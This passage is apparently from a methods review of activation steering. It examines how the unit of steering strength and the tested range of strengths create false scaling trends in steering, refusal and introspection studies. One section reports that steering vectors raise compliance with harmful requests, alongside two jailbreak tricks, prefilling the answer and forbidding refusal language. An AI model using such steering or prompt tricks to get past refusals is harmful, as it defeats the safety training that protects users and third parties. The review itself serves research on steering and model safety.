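Suppose first that the effect of steering is proportional to relative strength, with the same constant in all three models. The researcher who uses a fixed magnitude sees the effect fall by three-quarters from the small model to the large one. The researcher who scales by the residual norm sees no change. The researcher who scales by the feature norm sees the effect more than double, and might report that steerability emerges with scale. Both the fall and the rise come from the choice of unit, since we assumed the models are equally steerable.

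Suppose instead that the effect is proportional to the multiple of the feature norm. The researcher who scales by the feature norm then gets the flat line, and the one who uses a fixed magnitude sees an even steeper fall, to about a ninth. The researcher who scales by the residual norm also sees a decline, from 1.67 to 0.74, so the normalisation that removed a false trend under the first assumption creates one here.

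The second assumption is plausible. The RMSNorm derivation does not rule it out, because normalisation determines how large a change reaches the next module, but not how strongly that module responds. During training, later layers learn to respond to a feature at its usual size. In the small model, the difference between "about Paris" and "not about Paris" is 12% of the residual norm, and later layers may be tuned so that a shift of 12% produces the full response. In the large model, the same response may take 27%. A shift of 20% would then overshoot in the small model and fall short in the large one.

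Choosing a unit therefore means adopting a hypothesis about mechanism. A fixed magnitude implies that a model's response depends on the absolute length of the change, which is hard to reconcile with normalisation. Scaling by the residual norm implies that models respond alike to the same proportional change. Scaling by the feature norm implies that each model responds in proportion to its own natural contrast. A flat line is evidence against a scaling trend only to the extent that the hypothesis behind the chosen unit is right.

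The ratios in the example span the range that Wu and colleagues measured in Qwen3, although the real ratios did not rise steadily with model size. Depending on the unit, two models in that series could receive strengths that differ by a factor of up to 2.25.

### The shape of the dose-response curve

The examples so far assume that the effect is proportional to strength. Real dose-response curves bend, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain why with a simplified model in which each concept is a set of tokens and a token's logit is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. They steer with a difference of means, so their strength is k in this report's notation.

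Adding k·d changes the logit of each token z by k·M(z), plus a constant that is the same for all tokens. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after contexts that show the concept, minus the average after contexts that don't. The steered probability is therefore proportional to

p(z) · e^(k·M(z))

where p(z) is the probability without steering. The difference between two tokens' logits grows in a straight line with k, which supports Tan and colleagues' choice to fit a line to a logit difference. Probabilities behave differently, because they have to add up to 1. A token gains probability only while its M(z) is above the current average, and the average rises as steering favours tokens with high values. Most tokens thus gain probability at first and lose it later. If steering towards joy favours "ecstatic" most of all, "happiness" may rise for a while and then give way to it.

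The combined probability of the concept's tokens follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Suppose these tokens start at 1%, and each step of k multiplies their odds by 7.4. For k from 0 to 4, their probability is 1%, 7%, 36%, 80% and 97%. The second step adds 29 percentage points and the fourth adds 17, although each step adds the same vector. If a second model needs twice as much strength for the same increase in odds, its probability at k = 2 is only 7%, compared with 36% in the first model. At k = 8, both are close to 100%.

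Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested this on eleven models with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters. They steered towards 12 concepts, generated 32 continuations for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and used another language model to judge whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped. Some dipped in the middle, where punctuation displaced the concept's tokens. One dip in Gemma 3 1B came largely from the judge, which created an early bump by counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil at low strengths. A stricter judge prompt mostly removed the bump.

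The judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in nonsensical text, so these curves could stay high after the output became incoherent. In the theory, that damage is measured separately as the increase in the model's prediction error, which is proportional to the square of the strength near zero. Halving a small strength therefore halves its effect on the logits but cuts the damage to about a quarter. This suggests a middle range of strengths in which the concept is clearly present and the text is still fluent.

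A score that drops when the output degrades will rise through this range and then fall. Wu and colleagues found this pattern when they measured how much steering raised the probability of a target concept over a control concept. The effect peaked at low to intermediate relative strengths.

If the effect peaks at different strengths in different models, testing a single strength can rank the models in any order. Suppose the effect in models A and B is (s/p)·e^(1 − s/p), where s is the strength and p is the strength at which the effect peaks. The maximum effect is 1 in both models, but p is 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B.

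| Relative strength | Effect in model A | Effect in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Model A looks more steerable at a strength of 0.1, and model B does at 0.2. At 0.2, A is past its peak while B is still improving, so more strength would harm A and help B. If the feature norm were 10% of the residual norm in A and 30% in B, both models would peak at k = 1, and measuring strength in multiples of the feature norm would remove the difference. A researcher who tests only one strength per model cannot know this. Researchers can also line up the curves by choosing strengths that have the same effect on each model, such as equal damage to ordinary text.

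### Separating angle from length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva propose controlling the two separately. Their most general method replaces h with

h′ = β‖h‖ · (t·u + √(1 − t²)·w)

Here t is the desired cosine between the new activation and the concept direction u, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way. The vector w is the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to u. The factor β scales the activation's length, and β = 1 leaves it unchanged.

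For an activation that starts at a right angle to u, adding c‖h‖·u gives a cosine of c/√(1 + c²) and multiplies the length by √(1 + c²). A relative strength of c = 0.2 gives t ≈ 0.20 and lengthens the activation by 2%. Reaching t = 0.7 requires c ≈ 0.98, which lengthens it by 40%. The final cosine also depends on the starting angle. At c = 0.2, a token with a starting cosine of −0.2 reaches 0, and one starting at 0.2 reaches 0.38. Setting t directly brings every token to the same alignment but moves some tokens much further than others.

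Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether concepts are stored in the direction or the length of a model's activations. They trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in the activations of seven models. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the full activation, while those given only the length did little better than chance.

Length still affected the quality of the text, measured by perplexity, a score of how badly the model predicts ordinary text. With steering applied three-quarters of the way through each model, raising β from 1 to 1.2 at t = 0.7 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the scores for the steered behaviour by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Adding a vector just long enough to reach the same angle, and keeping the extra length, also did less damage than rotating at constant length.

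They tentatively suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has less room for other information. At t = 0.7 and β = 1, the part of the activation perpendicular to u has 71% of the original norm, and β = 1.2 raises this to 86%. But the next module normalises its input, which removes the difference between the two values of β. The benefit must therefore arise later in the stream. A longer activation may reduce the relative weight of what the remaining layers add in response to the steering, and so limit the disruption they cause.

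The angle has the same weakness as relative strength for comparisons across model sizes. Equal angles mean equal proportional changes to the next module's input, but a cosine of 0.25 may be ordinary for a feature in one model and extreme in another. Many activations also share the same angle and length, so Nguyen and colleagues fix both and search for the activation that minimises their estimate of damage. At the same rate of successful steering, their method kept accuracy up to 20% higher than plain addition.

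## Steering across model sizes: an apparent rise and an apparent decline

Researchers disagree about whether steering gets easier or harder as models grow. Some of the disagreement could come from measurement, because Wu and colleagues found either a clear rise with size or no detectable trend in the same five models, depending on how they ran the experiment.

### A rise in the Qwen3 series

The full study covers 17 open models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The scaling analysis uses only the five Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, because comparing across families would mix the effect of size with differences in training.

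For each concept, Wu and colleagues averaged a model's activations over three to eight sentences about it, some of which described it without naming it. They then subtracted the average over ten neutral sentences to get the steering vector. They first ran their naive pipeline, which uses the same multiple of this vector in every model, at a fixed layer and measured how much the probability of the concept's first token rose. The gain increased at every step from the smallest model to the largest. A researcher using default settings would have found this trend, though Wu and colleagues note that nobody in the steering literature had claimed that steerability emerges with scale.

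They then set the steering strength relative to the residual norm and replaced the first-token probability with a contrast. The contrast measures how much steering raises the log-probability of the target's words (Paris, France, Eiffel and French for the target Paris) relative to the words of a matched control such as Tokyo. They also selected the layer and strength by cross-validation instead of by hand. In each model, they tried three layers and five strengths on 24 concepts, picked the best combination on three-quarters of the concepts, and scored it on the remaining quarter, repeating this until every concept had been held out.

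A concept passes if its own vector raises the contrast, the control's vector lowers it, and random vectors don't raise it. The effect in the last row is the average size of the contrast.

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, hand-picked layer and strength | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Pass rate, held-out selection | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
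| Effect, held-out selection | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

The first row already uses relative strength. The added vector is as long as the activation itself, and it is added two-thirds of the way up the model. Someone who saw only these numbers might report that steering collapses in larger models. Wu and colleagues mainly blame the layer, which was too shallow for every model, but a problem shared by all five does not readily explain why their pass rates differ. Chance may explain part of the difference. The rates match 4, 7, 2, 4 and 2 passes out of the eight concepts in their first analysis, so one concept changes a rate by 12.5 percentage points.

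With held-out selection, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The interval includes zero, so the trend is not significant, but this is not evidence that steerability stays the same at every size.

### What produced the rise

The unit of strength alone cannot have produced the rise. The added vector's share of the residual norm ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 across these models, going up and down with no clear relation to model size. If the effect had followed that share, it would have gone up and down too.

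To test the causes, Wu and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment, combining raw or relative strength with a fixed or held-out operating point. All four used the contrast as the metric and the same 24 concepts, and none showed a significant trend. The version with raw units and a fixed layer, which was closest to the naive pipeline, had a slope of +0.22 with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62. Changing the metric was therefore enough to make the trend statistically insignificant, but only barely, and the slope differs little from the +0.31 of the fully corrected version.

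Measuring steering by first-token probability could easily create an apparent rise with model size. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of "Paris" by 7.4 in every model. A small model that starts at 0.1% reaches 0.7%, and a larger model that starts at 1% reaches 7%. The gain in probability is about nine times as large in the larger model, though steering changed the odds by the same factor in both. A contrast of log-probabilities largely avoids this problem.

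The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that correcting any one of the three choices (units, metric or operating point) removes the trend. Testing this would take eight versions, since each of the three choices can be corrected or not. The four versions above all use the corrected metric, so they can't show whether relative strength alone, or held-out selection alone, would have removed the rise in first-token probability.

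Choosing the strength on held-out data also makes the unit less important than the paper suggests. Within one model, a search for the best strength should find nearly the same intervention in either unit if the tested range is wide enough. The experiment therefore supports searching in each model at least as much as it supports using relative strength.

The search covered only layers at 40%, 60% and 80% of each model's depth, and every model did best at 80%, the deepest layer tested. The best layer could be deeper still, and it could differ between models.

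The weakest strength in the search was 0.25, which may already be high for readable text. In one Llama-3.1-8B example, a Paris vector at strength 0.2 moved a short story to a Parisian street and kept it fluent. At 0.35, the model mostly repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France". The contrast can stay large even when the text breaks down like this, because it only compares the probabilities of two sets of words. The flat trend therefore describes how strongly a vector can favour one set over the other, and may not hold for steering that leaves the text usable.

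### How much the flat trend can exclude

The published interval for the slope is narrower than the data allow if the question is about model size in general. Anyone can check this from the five effects in the table. Let x be the base-2 logarithm of the parameter count and y the effect. The best-fitting line has a slope of

Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 3.84 / 13.01 ≈ 0.30

which agrees with the published 0.31. But the five points lie far from this line, with a residual standard deviation of about 4.5. The standard error of the slope is therefore 4.5/√13.01 ≈ 1.25. With five points and two fitted parameters, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors to each side, so the slope is 0.3 ± 4.0. That interval is almost ten times as wide as the published one.

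The two intervals measure different sources of uncertainty. Wu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 24 concepts while keeping the same five models, so their interval shows how much the slope for these models might change with other concepts. The wider interval treats the models as the sample and shows how much the slope might change with another series of five. Each Qwen3 model comes from its own training run, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the difference between the 1.7B model (17.2) and the 4B model (6.9) is probably unrelated to size.

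The slope depends heavily on which models are included. It is −0.8 without the 0.6B model and +0.9 without the 1.7B model, and both values are outside the published interval. Adding Qwen3-32B, which had an effect of 4.9, changes the slope from +0.3 to −0.7. Wu and colleagues excluded that model from the trend because they had searched fewer layers and strengths for it. That is a fair reason, but a trend that changes sign when one model is added is not robust.

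They estimate that ruling out a slope of +0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models. More concepts would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between models. If other models in the same size range scattered as widely around the line as these five do, ruling out that slope would take more than 300 models.

One of the four versions in the paper's own comparison also suggests this. That version used relative strength and held-out selection, and its interval ran from −2.87 to +4.05, about eight times as wide as in the main analysis. The paper attributes the extra width to using three prompts per concept instead of six. But halving the number of prompts should widen an interval by a factor of at most √2 ≈ 1.4, so something else must have contributed.

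In the experiment, steering still had an effect clearly above zero in all five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A steep rise across these Qwen3 models is unlikely. Even at the top of the published interval, the effect would grow by only 3.3 between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, compared with an average effect of 12.

The data rule out very few trends for model size in general. The wider interval is consistent with a line that rises from about 1 at 0.6 billion parameters to 21 at 14 billion, and with one that falls from 21 to 4 over the same range. Wu and colleagues correctly report that they detected no trend, but this does not show that steerability is independent of scale.

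The results for the other families are also inconclusive. In Llama, the effect was 11.0, 13.1 and 11.0 at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, then 4.5 at 70 billion under the coarser search. It fell from 29.4 to 17.8 between two Phi models and rose slightly, from 21.0 to 22.9, between two Gemma models. Among four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, it ranged from 7.0 in Ministral to 21.0 in Gemma, a threefold spread that could hide a moderate trend with size in almost any short series.

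### A decline in Llama 2

The best-known report of a decline uses contrastive activation addition, a steering method that Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Researchers write two versions of a multiple-choice question, one ending with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The steering vector is the difference between the model's activations on the two versions, averaged over many such pairs.

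Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied this method to the refusal of harmful requests in the chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They steered at every layer in turn, measured how much more or less often the model chose the refusing answer, and took the layer with the largest change. The peak effect y fell with the number of parameters x, in billions, according to

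y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

The formula gives 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. With three adjustable numbers for three models, it can exactly fit any three values that fall and then level off, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the decline is exponential. At 1 billion parameters, below the tested range, the formula gives 1.66, which is impossible because a probability can't change by more than 1.

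Almost all of the decline occurs between the 7B and 13B models. From 13B to 70B, the effect changes by only one percentage point. Panickssery and colleagues tested each behaviour on 50 questions, so each question is worth two points. The evidence that steering weakens with scale therefore comes from the difference between the two smaller models.

### Dilution, units or a ceiling

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models drown out the steering vector because they do more computation after the injection. This is plausible because later layers dilute an added vector as the residual stream grows, but dilution would produce a different pattern from the one observed. The three models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, and steering worked best about 40% of the way through. The table shows how many layers remained after that point and estimates the vector's share of the residual norm at the end, as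 a fraction of its initial share. The estimates assume that the norm grows by 4.5% per layer, as researchers measured in GPT-2 XL, though the rate in Llama 2 may differ.

| Llama 2 model | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers after the injection | 19 | 24 | 48 |
| Initial share that remains | 43% | 35% | 12% |
| Effect given by the formula | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Dilution should cause a small drop between the first two models and a large one between the last two. The reported effect shows the opposite pattern. Steering may still be less effective in larger models for some other reason, but extra layers alone don't explain these numbers.

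The unit of strength could account for them. Ali and colleagues rescaled each steering vector to the average length of the individual differences it came from, so every model was steered by roughly the length of one typical difference. This is close to a strength of one feature norm, but averaging differences that point in different directions produces a shorter vector, which the rescaling then lengthens. For example, two differences of length 10 at right angles have an average of length 7.1, which rescaling stretches back to 10. Rescaling therefore lengthens the vector more in models whose differences agree less in direction.

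Suppose the rescaled vector was 20% of the residual norm in the 7B model and 10% in the other two. If the effect were proportional to relative strength, it would halve between the first two models and then stay flat, which is close to what the study reports. These percentages are hypothetical, but a twofold difference is realistic because the same ratio varied by a factor of 2.25 within Qwen3.

Distinguishing between these explanations requires the length of the rescaled vector and the residual norm for each model, both at the layer where steering worked best. The study reports neither, but the model weights are public, so both would be easy to measure. If the ratio of vector length to residual norm fell by about half between 7 and 13 billion parameters, the decline probably came from the unit. If the ratio stayed the same, the larger models responded less to the same proportional change.

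A third possibility is a ceiling effect. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, point out that a model that is honest 95% of the time can become at most 5 percentage points more honest. The same limit applies to refusal. In the 13B model, Panickssery and colleagues found that the refusing answer had an average probability of 0.78 without steering, so steering could raise it by at most 0.22. Adding the vector raised it to 0.86, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56.

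If steering adds 1 to the logit of the refusing answer, a model that starts with a 60% probability of giving that answer gains 20 percentage points, but one that starts at 90% gains only 6. Ali and colleagues found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering toward it at all three sizes, and they suggest that safety training had already pushed the models close to the refusing end. If safety training pushed the larger models further, it could also have produced part of the apparent decline.

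### One strength or a full curve

Hao and colleagues, including Ali, later tested strengths from −10 to 10 in the 8B and 70B models of Llama 3. They multiplied the unscaled difference of means by the strength, so their unit is the feature norm. On average across behaviours, adding the vector increased the target answers up to a strength of about 2 in the 8B model and about 6 in the 70B model. They describe the large model's curve as a horizontally stretched version of the small model's, with the same peak height.

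A study that used a single low strength would have found a decline instead, because the large model would still have been well short of its peak. The Llama 2 study did not test a similar range of strengths, so its result could also arise because larger models need higher strengths to reach their peak.

The stretch shows that the large model can be steered as far as the small one, but not why this takes more strength. The vector's norm might be a smaller fraction of the residual norm in the 70B model, in which case the two curves would line up when plotted against relative strength. Dilution by later layers would also stretch the curve, as would more robust representations in larger models, which is the explanation Hao and colleagues favour. They list the ratio of vector norm to residual norm as a subject for future work.

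The measured side effects only partly fit the explanation that the 70B model received a weaker intervention. When a language model graded the steered text, coherence fell much faster in the 8B model, as expected. But on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 70B model's score fell by 8.4% while the 8B model's rose by 3.7%, at a strength of 2 and with vectors built from 89 examples. If a weaker intervention were the only difference between the models, the 70B model should have done better on both measures.

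Some resistance to steering may be a real property of larger models. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupts its answer with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returns to the question while the steering vector is still active. The rate was 3.8%, and it was lower in smaller Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. Setting 26 sparse autoencoder features to zero reduced the rate of repeated attempts by a quarter, so at least part of the cause can be identified inside the model. But the behaviour is too rare to explain a fall from 0.21 to 0.08, and a model cannot correct itself in a multiple-choice test that ends at a single letter.

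*AntiPaSTO* (2026) finds the steering intervention by optimisation instead of averaging activations. Larger models seemed harder to steer with the default settings, but the paper attributes this mostly to how thoroughly the researchers explored other settings. After such exploration, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 43.9, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B never scored above 9.4. A study of optimised steering can therefore produce a decline with size by tuning every model with the same small amount of effort.

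### Growth in the Pythia series

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports the opposite trend in five Pythia models. The number of steerable concepts grew from 5 to 9 out of 23, and the average steering effect grew by a factor of 3.4.

| Pythia model | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts counted as steerable | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average logit-lens accuracy | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
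| Average rise in target probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

Billa counts steerable concepts using the logit lens, without steering the model. The logit lens converts an activation from an intermediate layer into a predicted token as if it had come from the last layer. A concept counts as steerable if, at the best layer, this prediction is correct for more than 10% of the prompts. The conversion starts with the model's final normalisation, which removes the length of the activation. The count therefore does not depend on the residual norm or any unit of strength, so the growth from 5 to 9 cannot result from the choice of unit.

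More concepts might pass the threshold in larger models because those models can answer more of the questions, not because they are more steerable. In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens was rarely right on questions that the model itself got wrong. The logit lens predicts steering well in most of the models that Billa tested, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across concepts. In the smallest Pythia model the correlation was only 0.42, so the count of passing concepts is least reliable where the trend starts.

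The last row does come from steering. Billa added the unscaled difference of means once (a strength of one feature norm) and measured how much the probability of the target token rose. The factor of 3.4 compares the largest model with the smallest, which has 160M parameters. But the probability rose by 0.038 in the second-smallest model, slightly more than in the largest. Without the smallest model, the fitted slope is 0.0004 per doubling in size, which is negligible compared with the average rise of about 0.03.

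To tell whether this growth depends on the unit, we need to know why the smallest model scored so low. Its steering vectors may have been short compared with its residual norm, or its target tokens may have started from very low probabilities. Vector length ranged from 2.4 to 149 among ten concepts that Billa lists for Gemma-2-2B, and longer vectors tended to raise the target's probability more (a rank correlation of about 0.7). But some concepts failed for reasons besides length. The vector for odd and even numbers was short, but it also pointed away from the word it was supposed to promote, so a larger coefficient would probably not have helped.

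### Growth of safety side effects in Qwen2.5

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered models towards traits such as openness or flattery and measured how this changed the share of harmful requests the models complied with. They conclude that this side effect grows with model size.

Their unit is again the feature norm. They multiplied unscaled differences of means by numbers from −1.5 to 1.5. For each vector, they computed how much the compliance rate changed per unit of the multiplier. They then fitted a line to these changes against the cosine between the vector and the direction that controls refusal in that model. A steeper negative slope means that vectors pointing away from refusal do more damage. These are the slopes for the four Qwen2.5 models, with and without two simple tricks for getting around a model's safety training:

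| Type of prompt | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request only | −22 | −27 | −20 | −29 |
| Model told how to begin its answer | +1 | −125 | −181 | −193 |
| Model told not to use refusing language | −32 | −66 | −154 | −242 |

The slope depends on the unit because cosine doesn't depend on a vector's length. A vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.2 moves the activation 2 units away from refusal, and a vector of length 20 with the same cosine moves it 4 units. If steering vectors take up a growing share of the residual norm in larger models, the slope gets steeper even when the models are equally sensitive. Dividing each slope by the ratio of vector norm to residual norm would remove this effect, but the paper doesn't report the norms.

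Units are unlikely to explain the whole trend. The vectors were the same for all three types of prompt, so longer vectors should have steepened the slope in every row, but the slope in the first row hardly changes. This argument has a weakness, because models rarely comply with a plain harmful request, which leaves little room for the slope to grow. The size of the increase in the last row is better evidence, since the slope becomes 7.6 times as steep between 3 and 32 billion parameters. If the ratio of norms varied by a factor of 2.25, as it did in Qwen3, and all of that variation steepened the larger model's slope, correcting for it would still leave the slope 3.4 times as steep.

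A correction of that size would erase smaller differences. Between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the slope in the middle row grows by a factor of only 1.5. The average change in compliance regardless of direction, a simpler measure of the side effect for the same type of prompt, peaks at 20.6 percentage points in the 14B model and falls to 12.7 in the 32B model. The slope also varies widely between model families at a fixed size. Among the three 7B models in the study, the slope for this type of prompt was −37 in Llama 2, −82 in Gemma and −125 in Qwen2.5.

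## When the range of strengths tested hides an ability

Some effects appear only within a narrow band of strengths. Researchers usually search for such effects with a grid, a fixed list of strengths tried at a fixed list of layers. If a model's band falls between or beyond the listed strengths, the model seems to lack the ability. Two equally able models can therefore score differently on the same grid if their bands lie at different raw strengths.

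### Concept injection

This problem matters for research on introspection, which here means a model accurately reporting something about its own activations without inferring it from text it has already written. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for this with concept injection, adding a steering vector for a concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at a suitable layer and strength. The other models did worse, although the trends across models were complex and depended on post-training.

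In smaller models, the yes-or-no question is unreliable. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that injections into Llama-3.1-8B changed the probability of "yes" by the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or about humans breathing underwater. They therefore used a localisation task instead. They give the model ten numbered sentences, add the vector to the tokens of one, and ask which one it was. A bias towards "yes" doesn't improve accuracy on this task, and guessing gives 10% accuracy.

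The grid covered strengths from 2 to 20. The vectors had length 1, so these strengths are fixed magnitudes. The 8B model succeeded only in a small part of the grid. Its accuracy was 88% at layer 2 with strength 5, 76% at layer 3 with strength 5, and 65% at layer 4 with strength 8. From layer 11 onwards, accuracy was at or below chance.

The best strength seems to increase with depth, as expected if the residual norm grows over these layers. A strength of 20 might then be too weak at layer 11 or later. Hahami and colleagues instead argue that a late injection leaves too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. As evidence, they show that after an injection at layer 2, the correct answer becomes readable only gradually between layers 4 and 20. Testing stronger injections at the later layers would help distinguish the two explanations.

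### Six models on one grid

In a follow-up, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) compared Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 4 models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion. They again used vectors of length 1, at strengths 1, 2, 5, 10, 50 and 250 and at every third layer, and took each model's best result. With five sentences, where guessing gives 20%, the 1B Llama scored at most 20%, the 3B about 65% and the 8B about 88%. Larger Gemma models were also better at identifying which of two sentences received the stronger injection. The researchers conclude that introspection generally increases with scale.

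It also reports results on ten sentences, as a baseline for models that the researchers later trained on the task. This test used only strengths 1, 2, 5 and 10.

| Llama model | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over the grid | 9.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Peak accuracy | 15.4% | 100% | 100% |

The average suggests a weak ability that improves slowly, while the peak suggests one that is almost absent at 1 billion parameters and perfect at 3 billion. Both numbers depend on the grid of strengths tested as well as on the model.

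### What the average measures

An average over the grid mostly reflects how many of the tested settings work. The 3B model has 28 layers, so testing every third layer at four strengths makes 40 settings. If two of them gave perfect accuracy and the other 38 gave 10%, the average would be 14.5%, almost exactly the reported value. The 8B model has 32 layers and 44 settings. If three or four of those gave perfect accuracy and the rest gave 10%, the average would be 16% to 18%. One or two extra working settings could account for the whole difference between the two models.

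The number of tested strengths that work depends on the model's residual norm. In the following example, three models differ only in their residual norms at the one layer tested. Each localises perfectly when the added vector's length is between one and three times the model's residual norm, and guesses otherwise.

| Residual norm | Working strengths | Average over 1, 2, 5, 10 | Average over 1, 2, 5, 10, 50, 250 | Peak over all six |
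|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 to 12 | 55% | 40% | 100% |
| 12 | 12 to 36 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 20 to 60 | 10% | 25% | 100% |

All three models have the same ability, but the four-strength grid makes it seem to disappear as the residual norm grows. Adding strengths of 50 and 250 reveals it in the third model but not in the second, whose whole band lies between 10 and 50. Hahami and colleagues don't report residual norms, so readers can't tell whether something similar happened in their models.

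Averages can also hide a response to the injections. On the task with two sentences, the Llama models averaged 30.2%, 41.6% and 44.1%. The researchers tested each pair both ways round, so a model that guessed or ignored the injections would score 50%. The 1B model must have been responding to them, but it usually picked the sentence with the weaker injection. The strongest injections in this test had strength 50, which may have disrupted the sentence instead of marking it.

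Training on the localisation task reversed the order of the models. The best training method raised the average to 60.6% in the 1B model, 34.7% in the 3B model and 28.3% in the 8B model. The choice of training layers may explain this order, even if smaller models don't learn introspection more easily. The researchers trained with injections at layers 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, which span all 16 layers of the 1B model but only about half of the layers in the other two. They then tested every third layer of the full model, so the larger models were tested at many layers where they had received no injections during training.

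### What the peak measures

Taking the peak avoids penalising a model for settings that could not work, but it still misses a band that falls between tested values, as the second model in the example shows. The real grid jumps from 10 to 50 to 250, and it skips two layers out of three. In the earlier study, the 8B model's ability was concentrated in layers 0 to 5, and testing every third layer covers two of those six. If the ability occupies the same fraction of depth in the 1B model, it ends around layer 2, and layer 0 is the only layer in that range that the grid tests.

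The peak also tends to be too high when individual results are noisy, because the highest result is likely to be a lucky one. For example, if a model guesses among ten sentences and each setting is scored on only ten answers, the chance that at least one setting reaches 40% is 27% with 24 settings, as for the 1B model, and 43% with 44, as for the 8B model. Deeper models have more layers to test, so their expected peak is higher even if no model has any ability. Held-out selection, which Wu and colleagues used for steering, removes this bias.

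Noise is probably not the main problem in the ten-sentence results. Each setting's score is based on 500 answers, from ten trials for each of 50 concepts. With that many answers, guessing would produce a peak of about 13% in either model. The 100% scores are far above that, and even the 1B model's 15.4% is a little higher than guessing would usually give.

The peaks are still hard to reconcile with the five-sentence results. The 3B model reached 100% with ten sentences but only about 65% with five, even though the five-sentence task is easier and was tested on a wider grid of strengths. The two tests used different sets of concepts, which might explain part of the gap. Until someone explains the rest, the perfect scores are weak evidence about how good the 3B model is.

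### What a relative-strength rerun would show

A better test would measure the residual norm at every layer of each Llama model, then inject vectors at each layer with lengths from, say, one-eighth to eight times that norm, doubling at each step. It would report the whole dose-response curve. If the 1B model stayed near chance throughout while the 3B and 8B models had clear peaks, neither the unit nor the grid would plausibly explain the difference. If the 1B model also had a clear peak, the original result would be a false negative.

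The models might also reach similar peak accuracy, but over wider or narrower ranges of strengths. If the larger models had wider ranges, they could localise injections at more strengths without being more accurate at their best strength. If the 3B and 8B models both scored 100% again, the rerun could not rank them by peak accuracy, so it would need a harder task, perhaps with more sentences.

### Studies that adjust strength to the model

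In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) set injection strength relative to the median residual norm of the sentence tokens in a nine-sentence version of the task. At a relative strength of 4, OLMo 3 32B answered correctly 89.6% of the time when they injected at layer 0 and 37.7% when they injected at layer 6. They warn that scaling to the residual norm does not guarantee comparable disruption in different versions of a model, and the same caution applies to different layers.

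Their study also offers a way to tell whether a model failed because the injection was too weak. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. The injection had therefore left a clear trace at the position where the model answers, but the model did not report it. A probe on the 1B Llama could likewise show whether the injection was too weak. However, a successful probe is weak evidence of the model's own abilities, since one was right 37.2% of the time in a network with random weights.

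In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) scaled each injection to the norm of the token that received it. They chose each model's layer and strength on separate calibration data, which avoids the bias of reporting each model's peak result. The model had to name which of ten tokens they had altered, or answer "none". They tried six kinds of token label, and the results here show three of them and the average over all six.

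| Labels | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in order | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| Letters in order | 62% | 46% | 70% |
| Words in random order | 58% | 27% | 39% |
| Average of six kinds | 54% | 44% | 66% |

Accuracy rises with model size when the models answer in digits, but the smallest model does best when they answer with the shuffled words. This shows that a trend can depend on the answer format even after researchers have tuned the intervention strength, though it is not a test of scaling because the models come from three families.

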